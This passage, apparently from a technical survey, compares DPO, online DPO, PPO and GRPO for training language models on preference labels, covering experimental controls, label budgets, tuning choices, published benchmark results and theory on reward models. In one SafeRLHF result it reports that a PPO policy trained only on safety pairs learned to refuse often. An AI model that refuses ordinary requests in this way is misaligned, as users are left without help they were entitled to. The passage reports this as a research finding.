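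The two sets of pairs labelled by the reward model differ only in the distribution of responses. The comparison between the human-labelled pairs and the SFT policy's pairs is less clean because the prompts also differ, and the reward model has 11 billion parameters while the policy has 770 million. A gain could come from the larger model's more accurate preference labels rather than from having a separate reward model.

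When it starts from the SFT policy, Swamy and colleagues' version of online DPO is closer to this control than to online DPO as defined here, because its responses come from a fixed policy. They sample 25 responses per prompt from the starting policy, rank them with the reward model and train on the best and worst. Picking the best and worst is a further change, which a control with two random responses per prompt would avoid. In one version of the experiment, the SFT policy also generated all the gold-labelled responses, so that both arms learned from the same policy's responses.

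The second control shuffles all the pairs that received gold labels during online DPO and trains a new policy on them, starting from the reference policy. The new run uses the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, but the pairs no longer come from a recent version of the policy being trained.

This design comes from Tang and colleagues, who adapted it from earlier work on reinforcement learning. They used labels from a learned preference model and trained with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared error. They first replayed the data in its original order, which should reproduce the online run exactly, and it did apart from small numerical differences due to hardware. This check is worth copying because a larger mismatch points to a bug. They also tried partial shuffles, which show how much the order can change before performance suffers.

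A single shuffle can give a misleading result because it may put many of the weakest early pairs at the end. Using several shuffles reduces that risk. The control should also be tuned separately, because settings that suit an online run may not suit a fixed dataset.

The next table assumes that the online arm has already beaten offline DPO.

| Control | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
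| Reference-policy pairs with silver labels | Matches online DPO with a static reward model | The gain comes from the reward model's extra labels, and sampling from the current policy adds little |
| | Matches offline DPO | The gain depends on training with the current policy's responses |
| | Does worse than offline DPO | The reward model's mistakes outweigh the benefit of more pairs |
| Online arm's gold-labelled pairs, shuffled | Matches online DPO with gold labels | The gain comes from the pairs themselves, whatever their order |
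| | Matches offline DPO | The gain depends on labelling and using each pair while it is still close to the policy |
| | Does worse than offline DPO | Pairs from later policies teach the reference policy little or mislead it |

A result between the two arms suggests that both explanations are partly right. The shuffled control requires running the online arm first to produce its data, so it wouldn't save resources even if it matched the online arm.

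### A design with 6,000 labels

Suppose each arm may use 6,000 gold labels, 4,800 for training and 1,200 for tuning and checkpoint selection. Arms that collect labels during training start with 1,200 of the 4,800 training labels, on the reference policy's responses, then collect 600 in each of six rounds.

| Arm | Labels before training | Labels during training | Labels for tuning and checkpoints | Silver labels | Policy updates |
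|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 4,800 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 240 |
| Online DPO with a static reward model | 4,800 | 0 | 1,200 | 28,000 | 700 |
| PPO with a static reward model | 4,800 | 0 | 1,200 | 56,000 scored responses | 700 |
| Online DPO with gold labels | 1,200 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 0 | 240 |
| DPO with a refreshed reward model | 1,200 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 28,000 | 700 |
| PPO with a refreshed reward model | 1,200 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 56,000 scored responses | 700 |

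Each DPO update uses 40 pairs and each PPO update uses 80 individual responses, so an update of either kind uses the same amount of text. The two arms without a reward model go through their labelled pairs twice, which gives $2 \times 4{,}800 / 40 = 240$ updates. The refreshed arms train for 100 updates, collect 600 labels and refit the reward model to all the labels so far. They do this six times and finish with another 100 updates, for a total of 700. The static arms also make 700 updates, but their reward model never changes. In all four of these arms, the gold labels train only the reward model.

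The first control trains for 700 updates on 28,000 pairs from the reference policy, labelled by the static reward model. The second shuffles the 4,800 gold-labelled pairs from the online arm, splits them into one block of 1,200 and six of 600, and trains on each block twice, as the online run did.

Offline DPO makes only 240 updates, so a gap between it and an arm that makes 700 could be due to the other arm's longer training. An extra offline DPO run with six passes over the data, or 720 updates, would test that without new training labels. Swamy and colleagues made a similar check. They started online DPO from a policy trained with offline DPO, and compared it with offline DPO that had made two passes over its data.

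Each arm is tuned using short trial runs of the same four settings, which combine two learning rates with two values of $\beta$. People compare 150 responses from each trial with the reference policy's, using 600 labels. They also make 150 judgements for each of four checkpoints of the final run, using the other 600. The standard error of a win rate based on 150 judgements is about 4 percentage points, so this procedure can rule out bad settings but can't distinguish between good ones.

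In the arms that collect labels during training, a reward model fitted to the initial 1,200 labels can replace the annotators in the trial runs. The settings chosen this way may suit the reward model better than they suit people.

The whole experiment takes fewer labels than the number of arms suggests because the arms share some of them. All six arms use the same initial 1,200 labels, and the three that collect everything before training share all 4,800. The other three each need another 3,600, which brings the training labels to 15,600. Tuning the six arms and two controls adds 9,600, for a total of 25,200, not counting the final evaluation. Each arm still counts as using 6,000 labels, because a developer using that method alone would have to collect them all.

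Repeating the experiment with another random seed takes 10,800 new training labels for the three arms that collect labels during training. The other arms can reuse their 4,800 labels, but their repeats then won't show how much the result depends on which pairs people labeled.

### When the online arm also chooses its pairs

The comparison with offline DPO is harder to interpret if online DPO with gold labels generates a large pool of pairs in each round and the developer labels only the 600 that look most informative. The two arms then differ in both the source of the responses and how the pairs are selected. The shuffled control uses the same selected pairs, so it can't separate these factors. If it matched the online arm, either factor could still explain a difference between the online arm and offline DPO.

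Offline arms can select pairs too. Han and colleagues study how to choose pairs from a fixed pool of the reference policy's responses before anyone has given feedback, which suits projects that send all their pairs to annotators in one batch. The design therefore needs four arms, shown here with invented win rates:

| Labelled responses come from | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 55% | 58% |
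| Current policy | 62% | 64% |

The headline comparison is 64% against 55%, a gap of 9 points. Using the current policy's responses accounts for 7 of those points when the pairs are random. Selection adds 2 points to the online arm and 3 to the offline arm, so in this example its benefit doesn't depend on online training. Two of these arms are already in the design. If the initial 1,200 labels stay random and shared, each of the other two needs 3,600 labels for training and 1,200 for tuning, or 9,600 in total for both.

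The random and selecting arms should draw from equally large pools of candidate pairs, so that neither has more text to choose from. Selection can also change the mix of prompts. The method in *Random Is Hard to Beat* first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then picks pairs of responses to them. A developer could find out which stage matters by adding an arm that uses the selected prompts but draws the pairs at random.

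The comparison between D2PO and online DPO has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it tests how pairs are selected as well as the reward model. D2PO usually collects gold labels on hard pairs, while the online DPO baseline doesn't filter for them. Singhal and colleagues found that D2PO generally performed about as well with randomly selected pairs, so selection probably explains little of the gap.

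## Offline DPO and PPO trained from the same labels

Offline DPO and PPO with a static reward model can use exactly the same labels, so matching the number of labels is easy. Choosing settings that suit each method is harder, and a poor choice can reduce either method's performance by more than the usual gap between them.

### A strong offline DPO baseline

Offline DPO does better when its pairs resemble what the reference policy would write. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons that judge helpfulness and safety separately. They began with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on an unrelated set of instructions. After DPO, 55.4% of its answers were safe. When they first fine-tuned the starting model on the safe responses in SafeRLHF and used the result as the reference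 policy, DPO reached 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra fine-tuning and 99.6% with it.

The same step mattered even more on APPS, a set of programming problems. DPO solved 0.24% of them when it started from a pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from an SFT model, while PPO rose from 13.8% to 15.1%. Skipping this fine-tuning therefore makes DPO look much worse than it can be. The step needs no new labels when it reuses responses from the preference dataset.

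Evidence is mixed on how response quality affects DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the preferred responses and less on the rejected ones. But Ivison and colleagues built sets of 10,000 pairs from the outputs of strong, middling and weak models, and the average scores after DPO were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. Pairs from strong models have better preferred responses, but the two responses in each pair may also be closer in quality.

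The next table shows the main settings from two studies that tuned both methods.

| Setting | Ivison and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO: $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| DPO: learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| DPO: passes over the pairs | 3 | 2 for dialogue, 1 for code |
| PPO: KL coefficient | 0.05, or 0.0325 with a 70B reward model | 0.1 |
| PPO: learning rate of the policy | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
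| PPO: responses per batch | 64 | 512, in four mini-batches |
| PPO: passes over the prompts | 1 | 5 for dialogue, 16 for code |

DPO's $\beta$ and PPO's KL coefficient multiply the same term in the objective, yet Ivison and colleagues' preferred values differ by a factor of five. They chose 0.01 for DPO after also trying 0.1 and 0.001. Forcing both methods to share one value would probably weaken one of them. Xu and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers, and found little difference. They didn't go as low as 0.01, so their DPO baseline might have improved with a weaker penalty.

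DPO training can also diverge suddenly. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* recommends raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. If epsilon is too small, Adam can keep making updates of almost constant size even when the gradient is close to zero. A larger value slows training, but a higher learning rate can compensate.

Another problem is that the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference policy. Training can therefore make the preferred response less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish language model trained with DPO-Positive, a variant that adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference policy.

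It isn't clear that other variants of the loss would strengthen the baseline. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 alternatives on school maths problems, using five random seeds for each, and none was significantly better. The test was strict, though, and one variant, ORPO, led by 4.1 percentage points but still missed the threshold after correction for the number of comparisons.

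Training loss is a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. In one of Li's variants, SPPO, the loss diverged to 84, but the policy solved 52.6% of the problems, compared with 49.8% for ordinary DPO. It is safer to judge each checkpoint by the text it generates and to count any gold labels used for this toward the budget.

### A strong PPO baseline

The quality of the reward model limits how well PPO can do. Ivison and colleagues trained theirs for one pass over the labels, following earlier work. Singhal and colleagues also cite evidence that one pass best avoids overfitting, but their reward models took longer to converge on some datasets, and they usually kept checkpoints from one to three passes. A larger reward model can be trained on the same labels, but it brings in knowledge from a larger pretrained network that the DPO arm doesn't have. The clearest design includes one PPO arm with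 a reward model the same size as the policy and tests any larger one in a separate arm.

The choice of KL coefficient can decide whether PPO clearly beats DPO. Xu and colleagues trained policies on HH-RLHF and scored them with a reward model that was not used in training. PPO scored 0.720 with a coefficient of 0.05, 0.718 with 0.1 and 0.629 with 0.2. DPO's best score was 0.611, so a developer who had tried only 0.2 would have found the two methods nearly equal.

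The best coefficient also depends on the reward model. Ivison and colleagues found that overall performance dropped sharply as the coefficient shrank with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but held up at lower values with a 70-billion-parameter one. They started the value model from the reward model's weights so that it could assess responses from the start of PPO. They also gave any response that reached the length limit a large negative reward, such as −10.

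Xu and colleagues added three further changes to PPO one at a time and measured the effect of each. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread. The second increased the batch size from 64 responses to 512. The third replaced the fixed reference policy with a slow moving average of the current policy. The APPS column shows the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContests column shows the share of competition problems solved within 1,000 attempts.

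| Version | HH-RLHF reward | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO made the model much worse on APPS. On CodeContests it solved fewer problems than the SFT model within 1,000 attempts, but more within 10 or 100. On HH-RLHF the three changes together added only 0.012, and even basic PPO was well ahead of DPO. Ivison and colleagues used a batch size of 64 successfully with advantage normalisation, so that size isn't always too small.

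Reusing old responses is another common cause of instability. Ivison and colleagues found that making several updates on the same batch destabilised training, and that more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made it collapse. They also tried generating 512 responses at once and then making eight updates on 64 responses each. This failed because the value model's predictions were out of date by the later updates. Recalculating the predictions before every update solved the problem and cut training from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

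PPO results also vary more from run to run. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares how training for helpfulness changed a model's weights under three random seeds. The average cosine similarity between the changes was 0.998 for DPO and 0.925 for PPO, where 1 means that every run moved the weights in the same direction. A comparison therefore needs repeated PPO runs. Checking that the repeats really differ is also worthwhile, because Li found that most runs with different seeds produced identical results after a bug gave them the same data order.

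DPO and PPO should both train on every available label. *TaP* (2025), which introduces a method for generating preference data, instead splits each dataset in half, using the first half to train the reward model and the second for DPO and PPO training. DPO learns from the labels in the second half, while PPO needs only the prompts there and learns from the labels in the first half through the reward model. Each method therefore uses only half of the labels, and not the same half.

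### Results on chat data

Ivison and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model built on Llama 2, with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. They limited each dataset to 60,908 pairs, except for Chatbot Arena, which has only 20,465. The reward models had the same size and starting point as the policy, and PPO used only prompts from the same dataset. Scores are averages over six categories that cover eleven benchmarks, and the SFT model scored 56.8.

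| Dataset | Source of the labels | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes by website users | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | People | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant. The gap is still small. Ivison and colleagues report two scores for the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback, 62.2 and 61.7, so chance or small differences between runs could account for much of the gap on a single dataset. The choice of dataset mattered more, as each method's scores varied by 6.3 points across datasets.

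The average also combines gains and losses. PPO led DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness, and was almost level in factual knowledge and instruction following. The safety lead comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3, both far below the SFT model's 91.8. On each of the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. Much of the coding lead and the truthfulness deficit comes from Nectar, where PPO was 6.6 points ahead in coding and 8 points behind in truthfulness.

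Ivison and colleagues then kept the policy at 13 billion parameters and changed the reward model. They tested each reward model directly by sampling 16 responses per prompt from the SFT model, keeping the one with the highest reward and scoring the selected responses on a subset of the benchmarks. The last two columns show the policy's results after PPO. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Reward model | Labels | Best of 16 | PPO, average | PPO, GSM8K |
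|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixed datasets | 259,851 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixed datasets | 259,851 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The larger reward model improved the best-of-16 score by 4.2 points but the PPO policy's score by only 0.6, and most of the policy's gain was in maths. Four times as many labels, drawn from several datasets, didn't improve the policy. Better reward models may therefore help PPO less than direct tests of those models suggest.

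Extra prompts helped only when they closely matched the test. With a 70B reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, the best policy solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 46% for the SFT model. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with any prompts other than those from UltraFeedback. Mixing maths and coding prompts into the general set slightly lowered the average score with all four reward models.

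In a smaller test on Llama 3 8B, PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one, while DPO averaged 64.1. The paper's text describes DPO as the better method here, but PPO has the higher scores in the paper's table. Adding the mixed prompts to PPO with the 70B reward model reduced its average to 58.9, largely because its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6.

Xu and colleagues found a larger advantage for PPO. They trained a 7B Llama 2 policy on HH-RLHF, and DPO scored 0.611 on their evaluation reward model while PPO scored 0.718. An iterative form of DPO, which repeatedly generates new responses, labels them with a learned reward model and trains on them, scored 0.678. In direct comparisons on 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO over ordinary DPO 42 times and DPO 30 times, with 28 ties. Human judges preferred PPO 45% of the time and DPO 29%. Both results agree with the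 reward scores, but GPT-4's 42-to-30 preference for PPO could be due to chance.

Their SafeRLHF results show how much the choice of labels can change the ranking. They first removed pairs where both answers were unsafe, then also removed pairs where both were safe. They measured helpfulness relative to an existing model.

| Training pairs | DPO helpfulness | DPO safety | PPO helpfulness | PPO safety |
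|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 71.8% | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs where both are unsafe | 2.46 | 80.8% | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| Also without pairs where both are safe | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

After both filters, every remaining pair contains one safe and one unsafe answer, so the reward model learns only about safety. Refusing is always safe, and the PPO policy often refused to answer. DPO did better on these pairs, perhaps because it optimised the incomplete labels less aggressively. The paper's main SafeRLHF comparison doesn't use the same labels for both methods, because it trains DPO on the doubly filtered pairs and PPO on all the pairs. In the unfiltered row above, PPO clearly does better, even though only DPO was first fine-tuned on safe responses.

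PPO doesn't always outperform DPO. The Bielik team trained a Polish reward model on their preference data, but PPO with that model didn't improve on DPO.

### Small policies on synthetic tasks

Singhal and colleagues compared three methods on the four synthetic tasks from their D2PO experiments, with 50,000 labels for each. Higher rewards are better, and the highest possible reward on Math Expressions is zero.

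| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with a static reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO with a static reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Online DPO with a static reward model performed best on all four tasks. PPO did better than offline DPO on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions and worse on the other two. The table has no error bars, so the 0.2 gap on Word Collector is too small to interpret.

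PPO and online DPO differ mainly in their loss functions here, yet the performance gap between them is often larger than the gap between PPO and offline DPO. PPO did worse than offline DPO on two tasks, but online DPO, which also uses a reward model, beat offline DPO on both. Without the online DPO results, PPO's might have suggested that reward models don't help on those tasks.

PPO might also have done better with different settings. Singhal and colleagues found that stable training depended most on the KL coefficient and the batch size, and that DPO's loss was generally more stable. They used batches of 64, and basic PPO did badly on APPS at that size in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Singhal and colleagues trained much smaller policies on different tasks, so a larger batch might not have helped, but it would be worth testing.

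### GRPO in place of PPO

Recent studies often replace PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains, GRPO uses a clipped update like PPO's but often has no value model. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. In the simplest version, it subtracts the mean, so rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, 0, 0 and −1. Preference labels determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant. Subtracting the mean cancels this constant, whereas PPO's value model has to learn it.

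*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* compares GRPO with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. For chat, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses in every arm. For maths, a program checked the answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4 models, and Math500 is a set of maths problems.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
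| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Both online methods beat offline DPO by a wide margin. Online DPO was ahead of GRPO on AlpacaEval and behind it on Arena-Hard, and the two were about equal in maths. These comparisons did not use a fixed budget of human labels, since the reward model already existed and the answer checker can label any number of responses. Offline DPO trained on labels from the same sources, so it differs from the online methods mainly in that its responses all came from the starting model.

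Li compared DPO with a version of GRPO on Qwen 2.5 models trained on GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems and DPO 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, DPO was slightly ahead, with 34.0% against 32.5%. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a small language model for statistics, dropped GRPO as unstable and complex and used DPO instead.

REINFORCE, an older and simpler method related to PPO, makes responses more likely in proportion to their reward, usually after subtracting a baseline from the reward. Ivison and colleagues expect their results to hold for REINFORCE-style methods, which also depend on a good reward model and a set of prompts, but they didn't test this.

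### Why the rankings differ

PPO's largest wins over DPO come from tasks where a program can check the answer. In Xu and colleagues' coding experiments, the model trained with PPO received a reward of 10 when its program passed every test and zero otherwise. With a 34-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 44.4% of introductory APPS problems, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model and 34.2% for iterative DPO. On CodeContests, when each method could submit ten programs per problem, PPO solved 22.4% of problems and offline DPO solved none.

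These experiments don't hold the number of gold labels equal. PPO tested new programs throughout its 16 passes over the prompts, and each test produced a new gold label. On APPS, iterative DPO sampled five programs per problem to build its pairs. On CodeContests, offline DPO had only the correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. Its policy scored zero and wrote many meaningless pieces of code, which suggests that training failed. With human labels, PPO would have needed a learned reward model, which makes mistakes that a test suite doesn't.

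The gap can disappear even on checkable tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter models that differed by 8.9 points on GSM8K scored almost the same on MATH, a set of harder problems, with 26.6% for GRPO and 26.5% for DPO. Li suggests that much of the GSM8K gap reflects whether the model presents its answer in the required format. Format can affect scores a lot. The untrained 3B model scored 62.9% under a lenient reading of its answers and 10.7% under a strict one.

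Model size can also change how the methods rank. With Code Llama 7B, PPO scored 29.4% on introductory APPS problems, just below the SFT model's 30.0%, but with the 34B version it was almost 6 points ahead. Li suggests that a model has to produce enough correct solutions before it can learn from its own attempts. Among five offline methods, SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, came last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. Singhal and colleagues' results with 125 million parameters therefore can't be used to predict what would happen with a 13B chat model, especially as the tasks and rewards also differ.

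Using identical settings doesn't remove the effect of tuning, because those settings may suit one method better than another. Li gave all the main methods the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, and used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and no KL penalty for GRPO. Ivison and colleagues searched for good settings separately for DPO and PPO, so their 0.7-point gap is a better estimate of the difference between what the two methods can achieve from the same labels.

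## Why a reward model can help without new labels

Online DPO with a static reward model beat offline DPO on all four of Singhal and colleagues' synthetic tasks, although both methods had the same gold labels. This is puzzling, because the reward model learned about the annotators' preferences only from those labels. The argument that it shouldn't help has four premises:

1. The reward model's judgements depend only on the gold labels and the network it started from.
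2. Nobody judges the policy's new responses, so they add nothing about what people prefer.
3. Both methods start from the same network, with the same general knowledge.
4. Training directly on the labels makes full use of what they show about preferences.

The first two premises rest on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $r^*$ be the annotators' true reward, $D$ the gold labels, and $S$ the silver labels that a reward model trained on $D$ produces. Then

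$$I(r^*; S) \le I(r^*; D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to argue that, in principle, generating more responses and judging them with a learned model should add nothing to the original dataset.

Some gains appear even when the reward model has the same size, starting point and labels as the DPO policy, so extra knowledge from a larger reward model or from outside labels can't explain every gain. In those cases the fourth premise fails. The inequality limits how much information the labels contain, but it doesn't guarantee that a training method will use all of it. Processing can make information easier to use without adding any, just as sorting a list of names alphabetically makes it quicker to search.

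### Responses that no label covers

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the two responses in it. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and annotators compare only A and B, choosing A two-thirds of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO fits these labels as well as possible once A is twice as likely as B. Many policies satisfy that condition, including the two below the reference policy in this table.

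| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Stays close | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Drifts to C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.56 |

The drifting policy writes C 85% of the time, although no annotator has ever judged C. Its KL divergence is

$$0.10 \log\tfrac{0.10}{0.45} + 0.05 \log\tfrac{0.05}{0.45} + 0.85 \log\tfrac{0.85}{0.10} \approx -0.15 - 0.11 + 1.82 = 1.56,$$

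and almost all of it comes from C. The objective behind DPO penalises this divergence, but the DPO loss compares the policy with the reference policy only on responses in the dataset. C never appears there, so the loss can't distinguish the two policies.

Sampling from the policy during training exposes the problem. PPO would draw C most of the time, and each draw would incur a penalty of $\log(0.85/0.10) \approx 2.14$. The drifting policy could be optimal only if the reward model scored C about 3.64 higher than A, which would mean annotators prefer C to A 97% of the time. A reward model that has never seen C may misjudge it, but only a very large error would make this policy optimal. Online DPO corrects the drift in a similar way through its pairs. The drifting policy's implicit reward for C is also 3.64 higher than for A, so a silver label that prefers A to C produces an update at almost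 full strength.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this idea into a pair of theorems about coverage, the extent to which the reference policy's responses include those that a trained policy might write. They measure it by the largest ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Global coverage, $C_{\text{glo}}$, is the largest ratio that any policy can reach. Local coverage, $C_{\text{loc}}$, considers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, the shortfall from the best achievable value of the objective is at most of order

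$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for offline DPO,} \qquad C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for training against a reward model.}$$

In the example, a policy that always writes C makes that response ten times as likely as before, so $C_{\text{glo}} = 10$. Within a KL divergence of 0.05, no policy can make any response more than about 2.1 times as likely. The same error in the learned reward can therefore do much more damage under offline DPO.

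The result for the reward model holds only if its scores are bounded. If they all lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy under those scores has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. With $R = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the limit is 1, which rules out the drifting policy. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05, a typical value for PPO, raises the limit to 20, which rules out very little. Song and colleagues also point out that even a small KL divergence can allow a very large ratio for a rare response.

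To test the explanation, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to offline DPO and estimated it from the policy's own unlabelled responses. This method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), uses neither a reward model nor silver labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the win rate measured with GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, while the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. These are averages over three random seeds. Sampling from the policy can therefore help even when the samples are not scored or labelled. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results on the same task, so controlling the drift probably accounts for only part of PPO's advantage.

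Moving probability to unlabelled responses can sometimes help. Song and colleagues describe three responses with overlapping features, where the second is halfway between the first and the third. If annotators prefer the second to the third, the shared features imply that the first is better still. If all three start at 33%, a DPO update could move the first to 67%, the second to 24% and the third to 9%. Both labelled responses become less likely, but the probability they lose goes to the best one. How well DPO extrapolates therefore depends on both how the network represents the responses and which pairs people labelled.

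### Judging can be easier to learn than producing

Song and colleagues assume that the reward model and DPO's implicit reward are equally accurate on the reference policy's responses. In practice a separate reward model may learn more from the same labels, because it has a simpler task.

Suppose annotators prefer summaries of the landlord dispute that mention the unpaid deposit. A reward model only has to detect the mention in a finished summary. A DPO policy has to choose one token at a time, so it must also learn which openings tend to lead to a mention. Shi and colleagues write the value of an unfinished response as

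$$q^*(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,q^*(y_{\le t},\, s)/\beta}\Big],$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the text so far, $s$ is the next token, and the value of a finished response is its reward. Say that $\beta = 1$ and that mentioning the deposit earns a reward of 1. If the reference policy goes on to mention it 80% of the time after one opening and 10% after another, the two openings have values of 0.86 and 0.16. The policy should then make the first opening about twice as likely relative to the second, although annotators don't care about the opening itself. The correct adjustment depends on the habits of the reference policy as well as on people's preferences.

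Shi and colleagues compare DPO with the two-stage method, which trains a reward model and then uses it to train a policy. With unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, which method does better depends on what the reward model and the policy can each represent. The next table adds online DPO and the cases where neither model can represent its target.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy model can represent the best policy | Two-stage method compared with offline DPO | Online DPO |
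|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal, and both optimal | Nothing left to gain |
| Yes | No | At least as good | Never better than the two-stage method |
| No | Yes | At most as good | Nothing to gain over offline DPO |
| No | No, with equivalent limits | Equal | Can beat both |
| No | No, with different limits | Either can win | No general result |

The online DPO in this table is online DPO with gold labels, since it receives true preference labels on its new samples. Even these labels can't always make up for a policy model that is too limited. In Shi and colleagues' counterexample, online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to improve online DPO.

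When labels are limited, a reward model can have an advantage over learning the policy directly, even if both it and the policy can represent their targets. Shi and colleagues prove this for an artificial task in which a response consists of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. A reward model can exploit this simplicity, but the values that the policy has to learn also depend on what the second token is likely to be, which spreads the signal over many more features. With $n$ labels, the squared errors in the estimated reward differences scale as follows, ignoring constants.

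| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model, fitted with at most $k$ features | $k \log d \,/\, n$ |
| Reward model, fitted with a penalty on large weights | $\sqrt{k \log d \,/\, n}$ |
| DPO, any estimator, once $n$ is at least about $d^2$ | no better than $d/n$ |

If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69 and $d$ is 1,000, so the first method's error is about one-fourteenth of DPO's. But finding the best 10 features may require an impractical search. The penalty in the second row makes the computation feasible, but the second method's guaranteed error is larger than $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds $d^2$. The proof therefore establishes an advantage only for the method that is hard to compute. Developers of language models use neither method to train reward models.

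In experiments closer to practice, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on between 1,000 and 9,000 labels, either as a reward model or with DPO. The reward model rated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward as the number of labels fell, both for overall quality and for safety. As predicted, training against an accurate reward model did better than DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but limited the reward model to its last layers.

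Swamy and colleagues attribute the benefit of reinforcement learning to a generation–verification gap, meaning that learning to judge responses well is simpler than learning to write good ones. If so, it may take fewer labels to identify a good reward model than a good policy. Training against that reward model then excludes policies that fit the labels but would do badly by any simple standard. According to Shi and colleagues, results from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also show that the policy must be larger than the reward model before the policy's limits stop mattering.

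Zhang and colleagues tested the contribution of the reward model more directly. They used single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF, with about 4,700 training prompts and labels from a simulated annotator. The policy and the reward model both started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter SFT model. In each of three rounds, the online arm generated eight responses to each prompt in a different third of the training set and trained on the best and worst. Another arm, DP3O, generates no responses during training. It keeps the original pairs and replaces each hard label with a mixture of that label and the probability that the reward model assigns to it.

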